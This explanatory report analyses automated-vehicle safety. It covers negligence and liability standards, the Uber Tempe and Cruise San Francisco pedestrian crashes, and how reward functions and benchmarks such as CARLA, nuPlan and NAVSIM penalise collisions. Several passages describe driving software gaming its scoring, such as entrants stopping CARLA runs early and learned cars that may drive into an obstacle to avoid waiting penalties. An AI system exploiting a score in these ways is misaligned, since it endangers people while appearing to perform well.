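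Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which an automated vehicle relied too much on another driver obeying traffic law. At night, the vehicle turned across the path of an oncoming car that was speeding. Its software had predicted that the other car would have to slow down to make the turn that the lane markings required. Instead, the other car went straight on, the automated vehicle made an emergency stop in front of it, and several people were hurt. The other driver broke two rules, so the company could argue that the injuries should not count against its safety record. But the automated vehicle could have waited for the car to pass, as a careful driver would have done.

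### The "computer driver"

Courts judge drivers under negligence law, but an automated car may not have a driver. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver". If the driving software caused a loss by behaving in a way that would be negligent in a human, the injured person could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The manufacturer could use the ordinary defences, including that the victim was partly at fault. In the United States, the federal government would still regulate equipment and the states would still regulate driving.

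*A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes that courts judge each crash separately, comparing the car's behaviour with that of an attentive and unimpaired human in the same situation. The manufacturer would not be liable if the car did at least as well at reducing the risk. For the person crossing mid-block, the court would ask whether such a driver would have slowed beside the parked vans or braked sooner.

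An autonomous vehicle's good overall safety record would not excuse a negligent crash. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Likewise, courts do not excuse a human driver for running a red light while drunk, even after forty years of careful driving.

Some lawyers would rather rely on product liability. Wittenberg, on a University of Illinois site, argues that strict liability is the most efficient rule because the victim need not show that the manufacturer was negligent. The victim would still have to show that the car had a defect when it left the manufacturer's control, that the defect was unreasonably dangerous and that it caused the injury. For a victim with a broken leg, that could mean paying experts to examine driving software. Showing that the car ran a red light is much cheaper, and Koopman and Widen call fault-based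 claims more efficient and cost-effective for ordinary accidents. They also argue, in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), that negligence suits everyday crashes better and would disrupt existing law less, while product liability keeps its more usual role. Their argument is convincing for everyday crashes.

In *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, Soh (2020) questions whether the law needs a driver. Soh bases liability on control, understood as influence over risks rather than over a physical object. On this view, automated vehicles are already under legal control, even with nobody at the wheel. If courts accepted this, legislatures would have less need to create a new legal definition of a driver.

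A human standard may also be too low, since a car with sensors facing in every direction might avoid a crash that no attentive human could. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, its maker would not be liable in negligence if the car did only as well as the human. Dutch pedestrians would fare better, because Article 185 doesn't depend on negligence.

The larger problem for engineers is that a planner must work out what a reasonable driver would do before anything has happened, whereas a jury can decide this after hearing about one crash in detail. People have argued about what good driving is for more than a century, and *Being Good at Driving*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, finds that there is still no common framework for it. According to *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*, by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a benchmark similar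 to the reasonable driver, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such standards give developers a strong reason to build in due care but do not specify how to do it.

### When breaking a rule protects someone

Suppose a cyclist is riding close to the kerb on a road with a solid centre line that cars may not cross. The lane is 3.2 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the 1.1 metres nearest the kerb, and the car is 1.9 metres wide. If the car overtakes without crossing the line, it passes 20 centimetres from the cyclist. Crossing the line by 1.3 metres would leave a gap of 1.5 metres. If the software never allows the car to cross the line, rewards progress and has no rule about passing distance, it may choose the dangerous 20-centimetre pass.

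The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which is legal and safe, though it may hold up traffic for some time. Designers should therefore be suspicious of claims that safety requires breaking a rule. Some organisations made this point about speeding when the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on automated vehicles in 2018. They argued that if overtaking needs excessive speed, the car should not have started to overtake or should abandon the attempt.

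Other cases are harder to avoid, such as when a car can miss a child only by mounting an empty pavement. British law already has an exception for driving off the road to save life, but the Law Commission found very little case law on what it covers. Human drivers also rely on tolerance. Prakken gives the example of illegally changing lanes to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming, which is widely accepted. Police may not see it or may choose not to act, but an automated car records its own speed and position, so every small infringement leaves evidence.

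Reed and colleagues used the responses to the Law Commission's consultation to see whether anyone could write the exceptions down. The 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces and charities. Some would allow no exceptions to the speed limit, partly because any tolerance might become the new limit. Others would let a car exceed it for at most 5 or 10 seconds to finish overtaking and avoid oncoming traffic. Most accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third accepted mounting the kerb just to keep traffic moving.

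Reed and colleagues conclude that developers cannot list the exceptions in advance. Even if everyone agreed on "only in an emergency", the car would still have to recognise an emergency, and no set of training examples covers them all. The disagreement among respondents is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because people can disagree about a rule that is easy to write, and a legislature could settle the matter by choosing 5 seconds.

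Their alternative is an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions according to what a society values. Governments would set it after public consultation and revise it as evidence came in, and the car would choose the action with the highest score. For the cyclist, the function would weigh the risk of a close pass against the risk of meeting oncoming traffic. Reed and colleagues did not supply such a function, and they acknowledge that nobody else had. They also see a problem with using it only in exceptional situations, because somebody would have to define "exceptional". If it applies all the time, cars could break any traffic rule when doing so scored higher, which could make them less predictable to the people around them. Reed and colleagues stress predictability, citing a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck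 from behind.

Koopman and Widen, by contrast, hold that computer drivers should obey traffic law, and that manufacturers who find a rule too restrictive should lobby to change it. They cite Tesla's recall of cars designed to roll through stop signs. Both sides agree that a manufacturer should not decide privately which laws its cars may break, but they differ over what a legislature should provide. Koopman and Widen's approach would work well for the solid line, because a legislature could let cars cross it to pass a cyclist when the road ahead is clear. It would help less with the child and the pavement, where the law already allows an exception and the car has to judge whether it applies.

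## How did the Uber and Cruise vehicles come to injure pedestrians?

Traffic law gives vehicles priority over pedestrians in some places but still requires drivers to take care around them. Engineers find it easier to program a vehicle to follow the priority rules than to take care, and two crashes show the harm that can result. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

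Much of what went wrong was in the design of the systems. The Uber system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and consultants found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car.

### Tempe, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the first crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental ADS, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It was night, but the road was dry and lit. The car was traveling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the 45 mph limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. She was crossing the road on foot from the median on the car's left.

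The car's log shows how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
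| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was already slowing a little for a planned right turn at the next junction. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

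### Every predicted path followed the lanes

Uber's software used an object's label and past positions to predict where it would go. Each label could have a typical goal. The software generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and it could do the same for a bicycle. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either.

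Herzberg's past positions should have shown that she was crossing, but the software discarded them whenever it changed her label. It could not determine her direction from a single new position, so after each change it treated her as either stationary or travelling along a lane, parallel to the car. It never predicted that she would cross the road.

Restarting the tracking presumably makes some sense, since software that has mistaken an object for a car may also have misjudged its speed. But it meant that the software had the least information about the pedestrian's movement when it was least sure what she was.

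Beene and Levin (2019) reported the findings under the headline *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and in one passage it attributed the software's failure to label the victim a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it explained that the system could recognise pedestrians and might predict a mid-block crossing from the measured velocity of someone it had consistently labelled as one. This fuller account is more convincing, and it suggests that a person whom the software identified correctly and consistently might have been safe in the same spot.

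Adding a goal of crossing mid-block would not have been enough to save Herzberg, because the software assigned goals by label and never labelled her a pedestrian. Keeping her past positions would probably have helped more, because they showed her moving sideways however the software classified her. The Texas team's car had a similar weakness in 2007. It measured speed only along the lane, for a contest that excluded pedestrians.

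Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers. Beside the crash site, decorative brickwork on the median looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

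Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing there, but drivers still owed her due care. Uber trained its human operators to exercise that care, but its software assumed that most things on the road would keep to their lanes.

### One second without braking

The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

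Uber built in this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in an experimental system. But the operator got no alert when the delay began. The alert sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, and even an attentive driver typically needs more than a second to respond to a hazard.

Once the second was over, if the hardest braking allowed could still prevent the collision, the software applied it. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

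A calculation gives a rough idea of what these rules cost. From the logged speeds, the car covered about 22.3 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, starting from 19.3 metres per second, its speed v at the point of impact would have satisfied

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60

which gives v ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph. An impact at that speed carries about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

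This is optimistic, because the jerk limit would have prevented the car from braking at 7 m/s² immediately. The table gives estimates under several assumptions, all with braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Braking | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
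| 7 m/s² immediately | about 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately | none; the car stops 1 to 2 metres short |

The last row uses the braking that police found the car could achieve on that road. A lag of a tenth of a second in the brakes would use up the margin, so it isn't certain that the car could have stopped. Still, the collision was unavoidable at that point partly because Uber had set limits well below what the brakes could do.

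The delay did more harm than the system's failure to brake when braking could only lessen the impact. When the delay ended, the car was less than 4 metres from her, and even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

Uber's software did not brake hard when a slower impact was the best result still possible. The specification permitted this harm, which was harder to defend than the slower impacts that UN Regulation 152 allows in its pedestrian test.

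The original Volvo had a system that could brake automatically for pedestrians, but Uber's ADS, when active, switched that system off. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a closed-course test by the British group Thatcham Research also suggested that the system would have helped.

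### The other causes the Board found

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked back at the road 1 second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

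They also found that Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. People are poor at watching automation that rarely fails, and in autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. Uber filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the footage, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The Board listed weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

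The design was therefore not the only cause of the crash, and an alert operator would probably have prevented it or made it less severe. But Uber relied on the operator as the main protection against the known limits of its software, so when the operator was distracted, Herzberg had almost no protection.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Its software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also moved its own radars to a different frequency, which let Volvo's emergency braking stay on. Uber put a second person back in each car and set up a separate safety department.

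Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. A gentle deceleration of roughly 2.5 m/s² would then have stopped the vehicle in time. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence about other crashes.

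Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the car in Tempe had been traveling at 44 mph. These tests did not show whether the software could brake without delay at 44 mph and still avoid false alarms.

### San Francisco: looking only at its own path

The most detailed account of the Cruise crash comes from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator, along with a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

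The pedestrian entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal while the Cruise car and a Nissan beside it were pulling away from a green light. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. The Nissan's driver fled.

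The Cruise software had correctly identified the pedestrian and tracked her for more than half a minute. While she was crossing the car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She did clear the lane in time, but Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that speeding up may have broken California's rule on approaching people in crosswalks. A lawyer could dispute that, because the rule allows responses other than slowing down. Either way, the higher speed left less time to respond to anything unexpected.

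About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths that Cruise's software predicted for them were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way but not whether they would hit each other. Nothing therefore prompted the car to prepare for someone landing in its lane. Cruise staff later said that nobody could reasonably have expected this sequence of events. That may be true of the exact sequence, but a car that detects a crash in the next lane can slow down without predicting where everyone will land.

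Judging by Exponent's figures, the Cruise car could probably have avoided the pedestrian if it had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have started braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the second impact and still avoided contact completely. That left about 2.1 seconds for the software to react. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact.

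A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second of braking. Under the reasonable-driver standard that Koopman and Widen propose, Cruise might have escaped liability for this impact. The same defence would fail for the car's driving on afterwards, because Exponent found that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before continuing.

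### Pulling over with a person underneath

A car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor bump can cause another crash. NHTSA had been investigating Cruise since December 2022, partly because its cars kept stopping on the road. Critics had also complained about robotaxis blocking traffic and fire engines. Cruise's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, describes cars designed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, in many cases by pulling out of traffic.

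The software chose its response roughly as follows:

1. It detected contact with the outside of the car.
2. It decided whether the object was a motor vehicle. It treated anything else, even an object it could not identify, as a vulnerable road user.
3. It worked out which side of the car the object had hit, using the object's last tracked position.
4. It estimated how severe the collision was, and either made an emergency stop or drove to the outermost lane before stopping.

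The software had lost its steady track of the pedestrian by the time of impact, but because of the cautious rule in step 2, this did not affect how it classified her. The error came in step 3, when the software registered a side impact, rated it as less severe and directed the car to pull over. She was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

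The car was already in the outermost lane, so this should have required no movement. But its map misplaced the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off and reached 7.7 mph.

Exponent identified the root cause of the dragging as the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact. But even correctly identifying a side impact does not establish that it is safe to move, because a cyclist who falls against the side of a car may end up in front of its rear wheels. The redacted analysis that Cruise published describes no step that checked for a person under the car before it drove off. The rule about clearing the lane was sensible for a scraped bumper, and its designers relied on the type of impact to determine when it was safe to apply.

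Her legs stayed in view of one of the car's side cameras throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. One wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The software eventually stopped the car because it treated the inconsistent wheel speeds as a loss of driving ability. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

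The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because it refers to a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. The safest option for this woman was for the car to stay where it was.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should stay still until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. Waiting would block a lane, usually for a short time, which seems a minor drawback.

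Remote staff are only a partial safeguard, though. One Cruise operator saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the company first logged a "minor collision" based on the remote team's report. Keeping the car still unless somebody confirms that it can move would be safer than relying on a remote operator to stop it.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise told the agency that a vehicle with the updated software would have remained stationary in this crash. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

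Cruise's focus on who caused the first impact also distorted its response. Cruise's lawyers found that its leaders had fixated on correcting news stories that held the robotaxi responsible. The leaders were right that the Nissan's driver had caused the first collision, but that did not explain why their own car had moved afterwards. The video they showed journalists left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company did not point it out in its first meetings with regulators. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

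### Later robotaxis

Zoox has had to solve the same problem. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi at a San Francisco junction and fell beside it (Carrier Management, 2025). The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles and told NHTSA in its filing that a stationary or very slow car could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off.

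Zoox said a separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, which covers part of what Cruise had missed. But a person can end up on the ground beside a car without an impact, so the car has to check for people there whenever it is about to move. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica in 2026, it stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed it to the kerb.

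## How much does a collision count in training rewards and benchmark scores?

Uber's and Cruise's engineers wrote rules for particular events, such as how hard to brake and when to pull over. A system that learns to drive by trial and error is instead trained with a reward function, and its designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a collision, on the same scale that rewards progress towards the destination. Researchers face the same decision when they build benchmarks, which are public tests for comparing driving software.

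The research that Knox and colleagues examined in 2021 penalised collisions far too lightly. The main benchmarks now penalise them more heavily, but a planner that hits people can still outscore a more cautious one.

### Putting a price on a crash

Suppose a 1 km trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route. A crash ends the trip and deducts C points, so a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − C. If C is 30, that car scores 20, which is more than the 0 points a car gets for staying parked.

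Raising C to 150 fixes that, because the crash now scores −100. But a car that sets off doesn't know whether it will crash. Let p be the probability that it finishes the trip, and 1 − p the probability that it crashes halfway. On average, driving and staying parked score the same when

0 = 100p + (50 − C)(1 − p)

With C = 150, this gives p = 0.5, or one successful trip for every crash. The car covers 1 km on the successful trip and half a kilometre on the trip that ends in a crash, so it crashes once every 1.5 km. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked.

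Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. In general, if G is the score of a whole drive,

p / (1 − p) = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_parked)

and the distance per crash is p / (1 − p) + 0.5, multiplied by the length of a trip. In the example, this comes to C / 100 kilometres. The car earns 100 points per kilometre, so it has to drive C / 100 kilometres to make up for one crash. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set C at 100 million, a million times the reward for a completed trip.

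### What published rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving software with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). They studied 10 closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For 9 of these, they could estimate the scores for a drive that crashed halfway and for a car that stayed parked. Seven of the 9 reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher score.

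One of the seven, from 2018, gave the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car earned 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. The car also lost 100 points for every tenth of a second it overlapped the oncoming lane, so one second of overlap lost it ten times as many points as hitting a pedestrian. A crash also ended the run, so the car lost whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. That loss was usually a bigger deterrent than the 100-point penalty, but it shrank as the car neared its destination.

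Another reward function subtracted 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. A third, published in 2017 with the driving simulator CARLA, gave one point per metre of progress. On the scale that Knox and colleagues report, it subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

In the results published with CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), a reinforcement-learning agent hit another car about every 0.24 km and a pedestrian about every 5.4 km under its training conditions. In a new town, it hit each at least twice as often. The reward may not be the only cause, since a learner can also fail to maximise a good reward. Knox and colleagues complain that these explanations are hard to separate because most papers don't report how the trained cars scored on their own reward functions.

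Only two of the nine reward functions scored staying parked above a certain crash. The stricter came from LeTS-Drive, a project on driving through simulated crowds. Hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at v metres per second cost

1000 × (v² + 0.5)

points. At the car's average speed of about 1.35 metres per second, that is roughly 2,300 points. Each tenth of a second also cost a little, so a car that never moved lost 120 points before time ran out, while a successful 40-metre trip cost only about 31. Driving successfully was therefore about 89 points better than staying put, and 25 successful trips made up for one crash. This works out at one crash per kilometre.

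Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine reward functions required driving more safely than those teenagers.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game. Their figure for drunk teenagers multiplies a rate of police-reported crashes by an estimated 37-fold increase in risk. The LeTS-Drive penalty rises steeply with speed. If the car hit someone at 10 metres per second, the same calculation would give about one crash per 45 km, which is much stricter but still far more frequent than the teenagers' one per roughly 2,000 km.

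All nine reward functions gave the highest score to a safe arrival. The low penalty for a crash relative to staying parked therefore matters when the car has no safe way forward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an obstacle that blocks the car's path. A human driver would wait, but if the reward function deducts points for every second of waiting, the total can exceed the collision penalty, and the car may learn to drive into the obstacle.

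### Why the penalties stayed low

The eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had all adjusted the terms or their weights by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. This method favours low collision penalties, because a designer notices immediately when a high penalty stops the car from moving, but may never run a simulation long enough to notice that the car crashes every few hundred kilometres.

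Keeping the penalty low can also help the car learn to drive. An untrained car crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts 100 million points, the car will learn that it scores higher by staying still, and once it stops moving it gets no more practice.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that the reward should describe what people want from the finished car, regardless of what the learner can currently achieve. They suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This answers the objection in principle, but they left it to later work to show that such training succeeds. A learner that crashes once in a million kilometres would also hardly ever experience the event that most affects its score.

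They also suggest expressing everything in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death. If driving were worth $1 per kilometre to everyone affected, and deaths were the only cost of crashing, the break-even point would be one death per 11.6 million kilometres. Many people would find that too lenient, but they could see the figure and argue about it, whereas few could tell from "−100 upon collision" how many crashes a designer had accepted.

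### Current benchmark penalties

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the current rules for the simulator's public ranking. The score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by

1 / (1 + sum of penalties)

Each collision with a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the sum, each collision with a vehicle 0.70 and each collision with a static object 0.60. Running a red light adds 0.40 and running a stop sign adds 0.25. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 100 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without incident. The rules list no exception for collisions that somebody else caused.

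nuPlan (2023) tests planners on short scenes built from more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. In its closed-loop tests, where the simulated car carries out its own plans, an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces the score for the scene to zero. Hitting one object, such as a traffic cone, halves it. A car also scores zero if it covers less than a fifth of the distance that the human driver covered along the route. The score has no term for red lights.

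NAVSIM applies a similar score to four-second plans that the software makes from real camera images. As *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) sets out, the score for a scene in version 1 is

collision × road area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The collision term is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a person or a vehicle. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe version 2, which adds multipliers for wrong-way driving and traffic lights.

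The table gives the score out of 100 for a run or scene that is perfect apart from one incident. The last column is for a car that never moves, although it should.

| Benchmark | Hits a pedestrian | Hits a vehicle | Runs a red light | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | 50 | 59 | 71 | 0 |
| nuPlan, closed loop | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| NAVSIM version 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 58 |
| NAVSIM version 2, first stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |

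*SafeDrive* (2026) describes the driving score of another benchmark, Bench2Drive, which also multiplies route completion by penalties for infractions.

CARLA's score fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to rewards. A car that hits ten pedestrians and finishes the route scores 9, while a car that never moves scores 0. In nuPlan, both cars score 0. NAVSIM scores the stationary car higher, but its indifference point is still lenient. Under version 1, a planner that drove perfectly in 7 scenes out of 12 and hit a pedestrian in the other 5 would score the same as one that never moved.

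The penalties for breaking traffic law vary just as much. nuPlan does not penalize running a red light, while NAVSIM version 2 penalizes it as much as hitting a pedestrian. Only CARLA penalizes hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a vehicle.

### Stopping early on the CARLA leaderboard

CARLA's developers adopted its current scoring formula in March 2025 because entrants had found a way to exploit the earlier scoring. According to the developers, a car could often score higher by ending its run partway than by driving on, because each further infraction risked too large a penalty. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the score was multiplied by 0.50 for every pedestrian hit, 0.60 for every vehicle hit and 0.70 for every red light run.

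Suppose a very bad driver hits one pedestrian in each fifth of the route. Its score changes as follows.

| Route completed | Pedestrians hit | Version 1.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 2 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 60% | 3 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 100% | 5 | 3.1 | 16.7 |

This car scored highest under the old formula by stopping before the halfway point. The new formula gives it more points if it drives on, even though it hits four more people. CARLA had good reason to object to early stopping, since entrants were competing to find the best moment to quit instead of improving their software. But a car this dangerous should stop, and the new formula no longer rewards it for doing so.

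CARLA publishes the number of infractions of each type per kilometre alongside the score, so a careful reader can spot a car that hits pedestrians, but the ranking depends on the score.

### How averages hide rare collisions

A score of zero for hitting someone sounds severe, but it applies only to one scene. nuPlan then averages the scores over all scenes. Suppose planner A scores 90 in every scene and never hits anyone. Planner B drives a little faster and more smoothly, so it scores 92, except that it hits a pedestrian in 20 scenes out of every 1,000. Its average is

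0.98 × 92 = 90.2

and it ranks above planner A. The scenes last up to 15 seconds, so planner B has hit 20 people in about four hours of driving. Real traffic would be less demanding than a set of scenes chosen for their difficulty, but nobody would put planner B on a road.

The standard NAVSIM test set, Navtest, has 12,146 scenes. Hitting one more pedestrian lowers a planner's average score by at most 0.008 points out of 100, which is too small to appear in results rounded to one decimal place. A benchmark could avoid this by reporting collisions with people separately and ranking planners on those first.

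To check their version of the score, Cao and colleagues evaluated 83 planners with both it and nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. The new score explained about 80 percent of the variation in nuPlan's, compared with 70 percent for the best single-stage alternative. This is useful evidence that a test requiring less computation can substitute for one requiring more. It is weak evidence of how well either score identifies dangerous planners, because nuPlan's score also dilutes collisions by averaging.

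### Which collisions count

nuPlan and NAVSIM count only collisions that they attribute to the car under test. The organisers have a practical reason for this. Much of the simulated traffic repeats recorded movements and cannot react, so if the tested car slows down sooner than the original driver did, a recorded car may run into the back of it. No planner should lose points for that.

nuPlan decides fault by geometry. The tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, or if its front bumper hits something moving. It is also at fault for a side impact unless it was completely within one lane. It is not at fault if something hits it from behind or while it is stopped.

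These rules are easy to compute, but they can be stricter or more lenient than a legal judgment. Under nuPlan's rules, the Cruise robotaxi would have been at fault for its first impact with the pedestrian in San Francisco because its front hit her, although a court might have excused a human driver who did the same. But if a car fails to slow down for the person who steps off the kerb mid-block, and she walks into its door after its bumper narrowly misses her, nuPlan does not count the collision, provided that the car kept to its lane. The car might lose points for a short time to collision, but a driver who made no attempt to slow down could well have breached the duty of care.

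nuPlan excludes any person or object the car has hit from its later measurements, so the benchmark cannot test whether a car drags someone after an impact, as a Cruise car did.

Version 2 of NAVSIM has a second filter, which compares the software with the human who drove through the same scene. If the human scored 0 on a measure, the software gets full marks on it, whatever it did (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). Cao and colleagues introduced this to allow for mislabelled data and for sensible rule-breaking, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Lawyers and engineers have struggled to write such exceptions down, and the filter avoids the problem by relying on what the human did in that scene.

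The filter works well for lane markings, but it also covers collisions, as *WA-JEPA* (2026) confirms. Recorded drivers rarely hit anyone, so a human collision score of 0 will usually be a labelling error, for example when the outline of a parked car overlaps that of the recording vehicle. But in such a scene the software loses no points for any collision, even if it hits a person who had nothing to do with the error. These scenes are probably uncommon, and the filter does not apply to the synthetic scenes in the second stage of the test. The organisers could still remove the risk by exempting only collisions with the object that the human appeared to hit.

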